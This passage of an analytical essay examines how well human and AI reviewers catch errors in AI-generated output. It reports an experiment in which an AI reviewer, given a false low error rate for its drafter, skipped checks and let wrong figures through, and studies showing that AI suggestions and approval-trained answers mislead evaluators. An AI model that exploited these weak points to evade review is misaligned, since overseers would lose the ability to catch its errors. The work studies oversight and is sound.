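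Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote the drafts and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed them. The reviewer could look up only one line of one company's accounts at a time, so the number of lookups measured exactly how much it checked. Lijo fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before the main run of 540 sessions, which would have cost $9.27 at list price.

The first part limited the number of lookups and used 25 faulty drafts at each limit. The third column below shows the values from an exponential curve with κ set to Lijo's estimate of 3.1 lookups. The last column shows the values if every lookup added the same amount.

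| Lookups allowed | Errors caught | Exponential curve | Equal gain per lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 32% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 48% | 62% | 33% |
| 9 | 100% | 95% | 100% |

The exponential curve does better overall, but the results also look like one big step followed by a straight line. The first lookup gained 32 points, and each one after that gained about 8 or 9. The reviewer's first lookup landed on the faulty line about twice as often as a random choice would have. One reason may be that some errors left a clue in the draft. When the wrong figure belonged to another company, the same number appeared twice. Across the limits of one to nine lookups, the reviewer caught 89% of these errors, compared with 44% to 67% for the other kinds.

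Koopman's random searcher gains less over time because it goes over the same ground again, but this reviewer gained less because it had already checked the most suspicious figure. Without clues about which figure to check first, its curve would probably have been straighter. The sample of 25 drafts per limit is too small to determine the curve's exact shape.

In the second part, the reviewer chose how much to check after being told the drafter's true error rate. Its instructions said that each lookup took 3 minutes and each escaped error wasted 10 hours. Checking all nine lines took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if more than 27 ÷ 600 = 4.5% of drafts contained an error. At a stated rate of 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in about three-quarters of the drafts. At 5% it checked every line in 54% of them, and at 10% and above it always did. In 96% of these reviews it made either no lookups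 or all nine. Records of its normal work would therefore contain data for the two ends of the curve and almost none for the middle.

Lijo then told the reviewer that the drafter's error rate was 3%, when it was actually 30%. The reviewer made an average of 7.2 fewer lookups per draft than when given the true rate, and it made none in 29 of 40 reviews. Only 12 of the 40 drafts contained an error, and the reviewer missed 9 of them, so 22.5% of the briefs had a wrong figure, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

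A third version also included an instruction for the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but this hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing, and 17.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

Across the three versions, the reviewer looked at a line that exposed the error in 20 of 36 cases, and it corrected all 20. In the other 16 it never looked at such a line, and the error escaped. The misses were therefore failures of search rather than decision, although 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a decision failure rate of up to about 14%. In most of the misses, the reviewer chose not to search at all.

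Checking could also be a waste. Lijo compared briefs drafted by Haiku and reviewed by Sonnet with briefs that Sonnet wrote alone, using 20 sets of filings and no planted errors. Neither method produced a brief with a wrong figure. The reviewer, which had no information about the drafter's record, checked every line and corrected nothing, so drafting and reviewing cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write alone and took 3.2 times as long.

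### Objections to the experiment

The reviewers were models, and Lijo accepts that the results are not direct evidence about people. A defender of the curves can reply that search theory is about coverage, and that any reviewer, person or machine, who never opens the source will miss an error that only the source reveals. This is fair for reviews with no lookups, but people also fail after they have looked, like the aircraft inspector who found cracks and then dismissed them as harmless. People would be unlikely to correct 20 errors out of 20. They also don't usually have a price list for their own checking, so the model's all-or-nothing choices may not resemble theirs.

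Another problem is that nine lookups exhausted the search. A long report nearly always has another source to consult, and a checker rarely knows that nothing is left to find. Still, people do sometimes search systematically. *Human performance in sampling inspection* (1979) describes an experiment with 60 students in which the stopping points of self-paced inspectors closely matched a model of systematic search. This supports the idea that checking is search, but it counts against the exponential curve, because systematic search produces a straight line.

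The hardest objection to answer is that every figure in the experiment had an exact source. Once the right line was on the screen, the reviewer had only to compare two numbers, so the task almost guaranteed a ceiling close to 1. Much AI output does contain figures, quotations and references that a checker can look up, and for those the experiment is a reasonable model. For the rest, the patent studies are more relevant, because examiners have no answer key and still did worse with less time. But those studies don't show how many invalid applications an examiner would miss with unlimited time. If AI errors are plausible enough that a careful reader would miss them, the ceiling could be low even where the search goes well.

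The direction of the curve is the part most likely to carry over. A checker with less time, or less willingness to use it, will let more errors through. Failed searches will probably also cause many of the misses. The shape is less certain because gains from checking must eventually run out, but may do so along an exponential curve, a straight line or something in between. The numbers don't transfer, because the aircraft, baggage and patent studies give no values of κ or the ceiling for people checking AI output, and Lijo's 3.1 lookups describe only one model working through nine figures.

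## The view that AI errors defeat judgement and not only haste

A wrong figure in a report looks like any other figure, unlike a scratch on a bearing, which stands out from the metal around it. A checker can therefore read the figure slowly and still have no reason to doubt it. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study based on simulated patient records, one AI-written summary mentioned a "decision to escalate diabetes medication due to worsening control". In the record, the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the drug, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test. Nothing in the summary looks odd, and the clinician who spotted the error relied on the full record.

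On this view, errors that defeat judgement are typical of AI output. A language model produces text that fits its context, so its mistakes tend to fit as well. A checker may search thoroughly, read the faulty sentence and still accept it. Spending longer on that sentence then achieves little, though checking outside evidence, such as a patient's record or a test of the code, may still help. Monperrus argues in an essay that plausible-looking code is harder to review than obviously wrong code, but names no study that measured the difference.

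If the view is right, the detection ceiling is low. Suppose that errors in one kind of document are hard to find but easy to judge, with a κ of 6 minutes and a ceiling of 95%. In another kind, errors are easy to find but hard to judge, with a κ of 2 minutes and a ceiling of 50%. The formula gives these detection probabilities:

| Minutes per document | Errors hard to find | Errors hard to judge |
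|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | 32% |
| 4 | 46% | 43% |
| 8 | 70% | 49% |
| 16 | 88% | 50% |

At four minutes per document, a checker catches about the same share of errors in both kinds of document. If the checker has 100 documents, 20 of which contain an error, doubling the time to eight minutes each adds 400 minutes of work. That catches 4.7 more errors if they are hard to find, or one per 84 extra minutes, but only 1.2 more if they are hard to judge, or one per almost six extra hours. With better evidence that raised the ceiling for hard-to-judge errors to 80%, the checker would catch 5.2 more of them in the original four minutes per document, provided that the evidence took no longer to read.

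### Programmers judging a single assertion

Search matters least when the item is very short. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge ten AI-written assertions each, at their own pace. Each assertion came with a short function and was a line of code stating what must be true of the function's result. About half of the assertions were wrong.

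The programmers rejected only 49.0% of the wrong assertions, and some of those catches were probably luck, since they also rejected 26.1% of the correct ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, so they couldn't use it to judge when to slow down.

The hardest error to spot was in an assertion that mishandles duplicates, written for a function that lists the items two lists have in common. If the lists are 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function should return a single 1, but the assertion requires two. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it. For a function that matches brackets, 82% rejected the wrong assertion, but only 18% accepted the correct one. Each of these figures is based on fewer than 20 answers, but they suggest that people often judged an assertion by how it looked.

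Programmers who caught a wrong assertion had spent an average of 123.0 seconds on it, compared with 97.1 seconds for those who accepted it. Slower checking may have helped them catch the error, but they may also have spent longer because they already suspected one. Ten other programmers thought aloud as they worked. In 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion wrong, they tried a counterexample, and in 14 of those 18 they did so to confirm a doubt they already had.

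Kaufman and colleagues also varied whether an AI-written explanation accompanied the assertion. Explanations added between 11 and 20 seconds to the average time but did not make the programmers more accurate. Explanations that left out one of the assertion's conditions led to worse judgements than exact explanations did, and to more confidence than no explanation. This is better evidence that extra time can fail to improve accuracy, because the experimenters decided who got an explanation. But the programmers spent that time reading more AI output, and they might have done better if they had spent it running the code.

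### What 36 people missed while overseeing an agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) set a longer task with more ways to check the work. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to build six small functions with a coding agent, an AI system that edits the code itself. In each of two rounds, the agent produced correct code for one function, a blatant defect for another and a silent defect for the third. Blatant defects failed the automatic checks, with a comment explaining the problem. Silent defects passed the checks, which the instructions warned covered only basic functionality.

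Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (27.8%) and in 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). The study has no comparable catch rate for blatant defects because participants could hand over their work only after it passed.

Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants the results for their first three solutions. In each round, more than nine in ten participants did something beyond the required check, so people did not check more often after seeing the results, but their checks were better targeted. The share who tested something specific to the task's requirements rose from 50% to 63%, and the share who recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. Practice may explain some of the gain. One participant also reported suspecting a trap after seeing the results, which someone checking ordinary work would have less reason to do.

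Suspicion may also wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. These times include the repair, so they exaggerate how much longer the successful checks took. The differences between tasks are more informative:

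| Task | Silent defect | Caught | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | Merged back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 | 8.7 |
| Attendance | Dropped members from their second class | 3 of 12 | 7.3 |
| Equipment | Kept a machine's first reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 7.9 |
| Waitlist | Kept a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 6.4 |
| Tags | Separated "HIIT" from "hiit" after merging them | 6 of 12 | 10.1 |
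| Billing | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 6.1 |

People caught the billing defect most often, even though they spent the least time on that task, including repairs. On the conflicts task, they spent almost nine minutes on average, but 11 of 12 missed a defect where the code used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". If time were the main obstacle, one would expect people to catch more defects on the tasks they spent longer on. The tasks also differed in how long the code took to write and understand, so this comparison is only suggestive.

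Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how each check went wrong. In 6 of the 43 failures, the participant relied on the required check alone. In 23, they ran a generic check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 5, they tested for a different problem. In another 5, they misread evidence of the defect that was on their screen, and in 4 they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

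These results only partly support the view that judgement is what fails. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants never ran a test that produced evidence of the defect. They may well have read the faulty line and accepted it, which would fit the view. But when they did have such evidence, they recognised the defect in 30 of 35 cases.

Knowing what to test probably depends on skill. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Kaufman and colleagues found no such effect of experience. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were also poor judges of their own success, rating their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect.

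### Judging after seeing the AI's answer

In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that training a language model on human approval made its wrong answers more persuasive to evaluators. This gives a reason why AI errors might become harder to judge even as they become fewer. But the evaluators worked under a time limit, so the result can't show whether they needed more time or would have been fooled anyway. The programmers in the two later experiments set their own pace and still missed many errors, though neither experiment tested the effect of training on approval.

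Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, studied how seeing an AI model's suggestions before answering affects people's judgements. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions, including whether an assistant's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, and which facts were true. Three raters answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the committee's.

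One form of help offered up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, in random order, with a short reason for each. On questions Sonnet got wrong when working alone, the committees' accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with it. The other form used Gemini to break each question into steps and fill in its high-confidence answers. On questions Gemini got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On questions the models got right, help raised accuracy by 7.3 and 11.5 percentage points, so overall accuracy barely changed.

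The drop from 36.7% to 20.6% is in how often a committee answered correctly. This only approximates the share of AI errors that people caught, because the suggestions raters saw could differ from the answer Sonnet gave on its own. Shi and colleagues also ran the conditions as separate studies and can't show that they assigned raters at random, so they don't treat the difference as a proven effect of the help.

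Still, raters often passed over a correct answer on Sonnet's list. On questions about deception where Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. In one such conversation, an assistant gave an answer that assumed the user was male, then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three unassisted raters called this deceptive. Sonnet's list included that reading, but its top candidate was that the denial was truthful, and two of the three assisted raters agreed.

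Large increases in median answering time did not consistently come with better accuracy across the sets of questions either. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Jain and colleagues in which raters relied on AI more appropriately when they received search results and evidence without the model's verdict. That result fits the claim that time helps only when people spend it on something other than the AI's own answer.

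Based on the published shares, even unassisted committees correctly answered only 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, compared with about 76% of those it got right. Much of this gap probably exists because some questions are hard for both people and models. Still, it means that a good model's remaining errors may be concentrated where a human checker is least able to correct them.

Specialists also defer to wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among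 the most experienced.

Those radiologists could see the image, so they had the evidence they needed to disagree. Their errors were therefore clearer failures of judgement than most of those in *Looks Fine to Me*. But a suggested category is much simpler than a written draft, and the suggestions were simulated, so the experiment shows deference to a supposed AI more than any special quality of AI errors.

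### Missing sentences in medical summaries

*For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, says that omissions may be especially hard to identify because the checker has to recognise what is absent. A doctor could read every line of a summary carefully and still not notice that an allergy is missing.

In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians compared AI-written summaries with the source documents. Without help, they found 50.4% of the important omissions, at 8.4 seconds per source sentence. With a tool that flagged likely omissions and inventions, coverage rose to 79.0%, at about 8.0 seconds per sentence. The 79.0% overstates what the clinicians noticed, because it counts every omission the tool flagged, even if the clinician ignored the flag. But all three clinicians highlighted more true omissions themselves when they had the tool.

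Here a cue improved checking without any extra time. A supporter of the lower-ceiling view would say the clinicians had needed better evidence and the cue raised their ceiling. But flags also shorten the search by telling people where to look, so a smaller κ could produce the same gain.

Checkers differ widely in how well they notice omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Shen and colleagues in which twelve radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of missing words, averaging 61.8%. A missing word is easier to catch than a missing diagnosis because it often makes the sentence read badly, while a summary that omits a diagnosis may still read well.

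Some kinds of machine error are much easier to remove. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words often turn a sentence into nonsense, and a reviewer who was present knows what the patient said. If those are the reasons, the share of errors reviewers can catch depends on the cues and evidence available, and no single low limit applies to everything a machine writes.

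### Human authors also make plausible errors

None of this shows that AI errors are harder to catch than human ones. People also write false sentences confidently, and human-written code often contains mistakes that look right. In the reviews that Kemerer and Paulk analysed, developers working at the recommended speed caught slightly more than half of the defects in their own code. That is close to the 49% that programmers caught in AI-written assertions. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a catch rate of about half is not unique to AI output.

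*Looks Fine to Me* also used planted silent defects, so it measured how well people catch plausible errors that they believe an AI agent made. Kaufman and colleagues used assertions containing real errors by AI models, but programmers didn't judge a matching set written by people.

A fair comparison would ask the same reviewers to check human and AI work containing known errors of similar difficulty. No published study seems to have done this. Several have asked the same people to rate both kinds of work, with similar results for each:

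- In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians noticed 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in those written by clinicians.
- For *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists found sentence errors in 12.3% of AI-written reports and 11.0% of the originals.
- *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Kaur and colleagues, in which 49 health professionals rated replies to patients by GPT-3.5 and by doctors. Their ratings for accuracy did not differ significantly.

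These studies counted only the errors that raters noticed. If raters found 11 errors in each of two sets of documents, but one set contained 15 and the other 40, they would have caught 73% of the errors in the first set and 28% in the second. So even when the numbers of noticed errors are similar, the numbers missed could differ greatly, in either direction.

Kaur and colleagues also asked the health professionals who had written the replies. They correctly identified 73% of the AI messages but only 50% of the genuine ones. When readers can't tell the two apart, any difference in how they check would have to come from the errors themselves. In most workplaces, the checker knows that an AI system wrote the draft and may trust it too much or too little for that reason.

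### Telling a lower ceiling from a slower search

As with the error rates of industrial inspectors, a single catch rate is consistent with either haste or failed judgement. The programmers who judged assertions spent an average of about 110 seconds on each wrong one and rejected 49% of them. If the ceiling is 100% and the curve starts at zero, κ is about 163 seconds, and doubling the time would raise detection to 74%. If the ceiling is 50%, doubling the time would barely raise detection. Only results at much longer times, for the same people and the same errors, can show which explanation is right.

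A detection curve can seem to level off even when every error is catchable in the end. Suppose that half of all errors have a κ of 2 minutes and the other half a κ of an hour. Detection is 55% after 8 minutes and only 62% after 16, which looks like a ceiling, but it reaches 82% after an hour. The catch rates in *Looks Fine to Me* ranged from 8% to 75% between tasks, so a mixture of easy and very hard errors is realistic. Whether the ceiling is real hardly affects how many errors escape a reviewer who will never spend an hour on one document, but it does affect the remedy. Better-directed search could recover the harder half of the errors, whereas a real failure of judgement calls for better evidence or a more knowledgeable checker.

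Pointing the checker to the faulty passage is a more direct test. If someone who missed an error now sees that the passage is wrong, they originally failed to find the error. If they still accept the passage, more searching would not have helped. Putting the source next to the passage would then show whether they lacked evidence or could not interpret it.

The assertions came close to this test because each was short enough to read in full, and programmers still accepted half of the wrong ones. But checking code also means searching for inputs that might break it. If one in ten of the examples a programmer might try would expose an error, seven tries would find it about half the time and twenty tries 88% of the time. A programmer who keeps trying examples therefore has a higher ceiling and a large κ, while one who only rereads the assertion could stay at a low ceiling indefinitely.

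## The view that reviewers set their own depth, so rate explains little

A factory inspector has to keep up with the belt, but someone checking an AI-written report can usually take as long as they like, or skip the check. On this view, the time they spend depends on how much they trust the system, how much an error would matter and how tedious the checking is. A fast pace then results from trust or weak incentives. If a manager halves the number of reports in the queue, reviewers may give each one the same quick look and have more idle time.

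People give much the same reasons when researchers ask about their checking habits. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking AI output, 75% said they did so at least sometimes and 24% rarely or never. Common reasons for checking were mistakes they had seen before and work they would have to answer for. Those who didn't check said they trusted the system, used it only for unimportant things, or felt that checking defeated the purpose. One explained, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Others had checked at first and stopped once the results seemed reliable.

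These answers show what people think they do, and some people may count a glance as a check. About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts something they know. Kelley and colleagues point out that people who wait for a suspicious result may skip the check when errors are hard to spot.

### How belief sets the time

The detection curve itself shows why belief could matter so much. Suppose that κ is 2 minutes, the ceiling is 1, and an escaped error costs the checker an hour of trouble. A checker who believes that one report in ten contains an error expects to lose 6 minutes per report by not checking. Each extra minute of checking saves less than the one before, so the checker should stop when another second of work saves only a second of expected trouble. For the exponential curve with a ceiling of 1, that happens at

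time = κ × ln(believed error rate × cost of an escaped error ÷ κ)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the result is negative, the checker does best not to check at all. These are the times for four different beliefs:

| Believed error rate | Time the checker chooses | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | None | 0% |
| 5% | 0.8 minutes | 33% |
| 10% | 2.2 minutes | 67% |
| 20% | 3.6 minutes | 83% |

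Few people would do this calculation, but when Lijo understated the drafter's error rate, the AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment behaved rather like the checker in the first row. Giving all four checkers ten minutes per report instead of five would change nothing. Persuading the second checker that the error rate is 20% would more than double the share of errors caught.

The loss in the formula is the checker's own loss from an escaped error. If that error loses the organisation a hundred hours but the checker only one, the checker will stop far too early from the organisation's point of view.

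### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself. In an error of commission, a person accepts wrong advice, such as a false figure in an AI summary. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem, such as a bug in code, because the system did not flag it.

Wrong advice can be very persuasive. In an experiment described in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), people choosing between job candidates showed little bias when they worked alone. When they saw recommendations from a severely biased simulated AI system, they followed them around 90% of the time.

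Trust could produce such errors by making a person stop checking early, or by changing what they conclude from evidence they have already seen. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, come close to isolating the effect on conclusions. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10, and asked for their own mark. A list next to the work showed which of its five answers were right, so the teachers had almost nothing to search for. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers and 2 for the rest, so the 5 was either too harsh or too lenient. They also told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an algorithm had given the mark.

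When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.58 points for those who thought it came from an algorithm. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the teachers, the algorithm label increased the distance from the fair mark by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

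A teacher who left the harsh mark unchanged would have been off by 3 points, so both groups corrected about half of the error, and the label changed the correction by about a tenth. This effect is modest, but extra time probably would not have removed it, because the teachers already had the answers in front of them.

The reason for the effect is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of it to teachers seeing a harsh algorithm as competent. But they also report that teachers rated colleagues as more able than the algorithm in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Teachers gave these ratings after marking the work, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

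People can also trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked online participants to judge whether statements were true, using an AI system's estimate of the probability that each was true. Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, as this view predicts, but the effect on the quality of their own information was small. They also gave the AI's estimate too little weight. They would have been more accurate if they had followed the AI on the statements where it was confident. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to participants' overconfidence in their own judgement.

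### Early errors, extra work and a bonus

If belief, effort and incentives determine how deeply people check, changing them should change the results. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this on 2,784 online workers in *Bias in the Loop*. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse-gas figure supposedly extracted from it by an AI system, and decided whether the figure was correct. The researchers had actually chosen the figures. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

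To vary belief, the researchers made the first three figures either all correct or all wrong. This had no meaningful effect on how people judged the other seven. To vary incentives, they offered half of the workers a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth. This made no meaningful difference either.

Extra work did reduce rejections. Half of the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and they let more errors through but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for other factors. These workers may have looked less closely to avoid the typing, or they may have noticed just as many problems and not bothered to object. Either would reduce both correct and mistaken rejections.

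The two null results are weaker evidence against the view than they seem. Three wrong figures can lower people's trust only if they notice the errors. The bonus averaged 7.5 pence per worker, on top of a fixed £1.95. Because the £1.95 was fixed, workers who finished sooner earned more per hour, so they had a reason to hurry even though nobody set their pace.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured. Among the 1,230 workers who had completed a survey a week earlier, those more favourable towards AI and automation let more errors through. Sceptics were more accurate overall, despite raising more false alarms. This fits the idea that trust determines how carefully people check, but the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways.

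Time spent on the task had almost no correlation with accuracy (below 0.04), and workers averaged 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not. Taken alone, this is good evidence that rate explains little. But when Beck and colleagues divided workers into four groups by total time and adjusted for other factors, the slower groups caught more errors and were more accurate, though they also raised more false alarms. A few very long times may have obscured this pattern in the correlation, since time when a worker leaves the page open during lunch is counted as time spent checking.

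Detection depended much more on the kind of error than on any of this. Workers caught 82% of figures with misspelt or transposed digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. In one table, 79% of workers rejected a correct AI figure because seeing why it was correct required knowing two ways of counting emissions from electricity. These results fit a failure of judgement better than a decision to check lightly.

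### Twice as many pull requests

The experiments involved short tasks with no real consequences. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) instead followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the product. By the end of the study, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

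| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment. The share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11% to 32%, and because the total also grew, the number with no human review rose roughly ninefold.

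He et al. conclude that the company kept up by routing work around human review, although dividing the number of pull requests by the number of reviewers would suggest that people were reviewing twice as fast. Pull requests that did get a comment took longer than before, with the slowest tenth taking at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase. An average pace would mix these with changes that reviewers approved at a glance and changes that no human opened, so it would not describe how anyone worked.

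This partly supports the view that reviewers set their own depth. When they had more work, people changed which items got a proper check rather than speeding up every check equally. But the pressure came from volume, and there is little sign that greater trust in AI was the cause. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size, those attributed to AI were about as likely as the rest to get a human review. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge.

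*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Humans consistently reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use. The rate for those with detectable AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after adjusting for who submitted them. The gap may therefore reflect a few prolific contributors more than how reviewers regard AI code in general. Comments per thousand lines fell for both kinds, but this measure, like SmartBear's defect density, can fall simply because reviewers have more lines to read.

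### Why reverts stayed flat

At the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts (pull requests that undo an earlier change) fell slightly as a share of all pull requests even as review became thinner. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-attributed change with a bug fix within two weeks than with a new feature.

One reading is that review remained effective. The automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, and reviewers may have saved their comments for the changes that needed them. Comments are also a rough measure of attention, because someone can read a change carefully, find nothing wrong and approve it without commenting.

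The other reading is that reverts are a poor measure of escaped errors. Developers revert a change only if somebody notices the problem, traces it to that change, and decides that undoing the change is easier than fixing it. Suppose 10 in 100 changes contain an error and the share caught in review falls from 50% to 40%. Escaped errors then rise from 5 to 6 per 100 changes. If one escaped error in ten leads to a revert, reverts caused by these errors rise from 0.5% to 0.6% of changes, an increase that would be easy to miss among reverts made for other reasons.

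The share of errors that reviewers catch could even halve without more errors escaping. If 9 in 100 changes used to contain an error and reviewers caught 50% of them, and now 6 in 100 do and reviewers catch 25%, then 4.5 errors per 100 changes escape in both cases. The revert rate would stay steady because the code had improved, but a manager might take it as proof that reviewers were still as effective as before.

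He and colleagues take their result only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, because a large rise in errors serious enough for developers to undo quickly would probably have shown up. The data can't show how many errors the reviewers caught, or whether they would have caught more by slowing down.

### Longer reviews and unreviewed merges

Another set of figures seems to show reviews becoming much slower and less common at the same time. Osmani's essay *Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that the median review takes 441.5% longer and 31.3% more pull requests go through with no review. The figures come from Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), which uses two years of records from 22,000 developers to compare each team's two quarters of lowest AI tool use with its two quarters of highest use.

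Faros has a commercial interest in the result. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, its product lets organisations "observe, optimize, and govern AI coding at scale". The report argues that hiring more reviewers treats only a symptom and that companies must tackle the problem while the code is being generated, which is when the product operates. The numbers may still be right, but Faros chose what to measure and how to present it.

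The figures are also weaker evidence about checking than they appear. The 31.3% is a relative increase, so if 10% of pull requests used to go through unreviewed, about 13% would now. Time in review can also include time when nobody is reading the code. Faros' *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?* presents the 441.5% as a measure of workflow, next to a 156.6% increase in the wait for a first review. If a change sits untouched for three days and then gets a two-minute look, only the two minutes count as review time on the detection curve. Other changes at these companies during the two years in which AI use grew could also explain part of the increase.

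Osmani argues that the unreviewed merges show reviewers couldn't keep up, and that "nobody chose" to stop reviewing. This counts against the idea that people set their own depth, because it makes volume the cause. But someone had to merge each of those changes without waiting for a reviewer, or set up a system that allowed it, so people still decided what to give up under the pressure of volume.

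### When the pace is imposed

One objection to this view is that many reviewers don't choose their own pace. Some have quotas or deadlines. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that sets quotas for people reviewing AI output and counts the errors they miss, so the best evidence comes from other fields, where people had less time but hadn't decided that the work needed less care. Patent examiners granted more applications when promotion cut the time they had for each one, and radiologists missed more when researchers made them read at double speed.

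On AI output, *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (Zhou, Serebrenik and Nolte, 2026) reports interviews with four people who took part in a 28-hour programming contest. All four wanted to check or adjust what the AI produced, although no team had rules about it. One normally gave the AI small tasks so that the results were easy to review, but had to accept bigger pieces of code during the contest. Another had enough programming experience but not enough mathematics, and often couldn't tell whether the AI was doing the right thing. More time would have helped the first participant but might not have helped the second.

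Four volunteers are too few to show how common either problem is, but the first case shows that a time limit causes checkers to miss more errors only if it is shorter than the time they would have chosen. In the earlier example, the checker who believed that 10% of reports contained an error chose 2.2 minutes per report and caught 67% of errors. A quota that allows one minute per report would reduce that to 39%, and relaxing the quota would bring it back up, but a quota that allows five minutes would have no effect.

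Even a freely chosen pace can cause reviewers to miss errors. A driver who speeds because they are late may crash because of the speed, and a reviewer who skips the source documents because they trust the AI will miss the errors that only those documents reveal. "Rate explains little" therefore goes too far as a general claim, because even when trust explains why a reviewer hurried, hurrying may still be why they missed the errors. The claim holds better for the Greek teachers, whose trust affected their marks when there was almost nothing left to look for.

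The distinction matters most when choosing a remedy. Reviewers whose workload forces them to hurry need fewer items or more colleagues, while those who hurry because they expect no errors need a reason to expect some, or a larger personal stake in finding them. Both causes could have applied to the same person at the company with the doubled output. That reviewer might have commented carefully on three pull requests a month and approved the others with little scrutiny because there were too many and the automated reviewer had already passed them.

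## Whether checkers still find errors when errors are rare

If one AI-generated report in a hundred contains an error, a reviewer can easily check fifty in a row without finding one. Under the simplest version of the view that inspection-rate curves transfer to AI output, the rate of undetected errors is the error prevalence multiplied by the share of errors missed. This works only if reviewers miss the same share when errors are rare. The view that reviewers choose how thoroughly to check predicts that they will miss a larger share, because people who rarely find errors have less reason to look hard. If that is right, a curve measured where 5% or 20% of items are faulty will overstate detection where only 1% or 0.1% are.

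### Defect rates in factories

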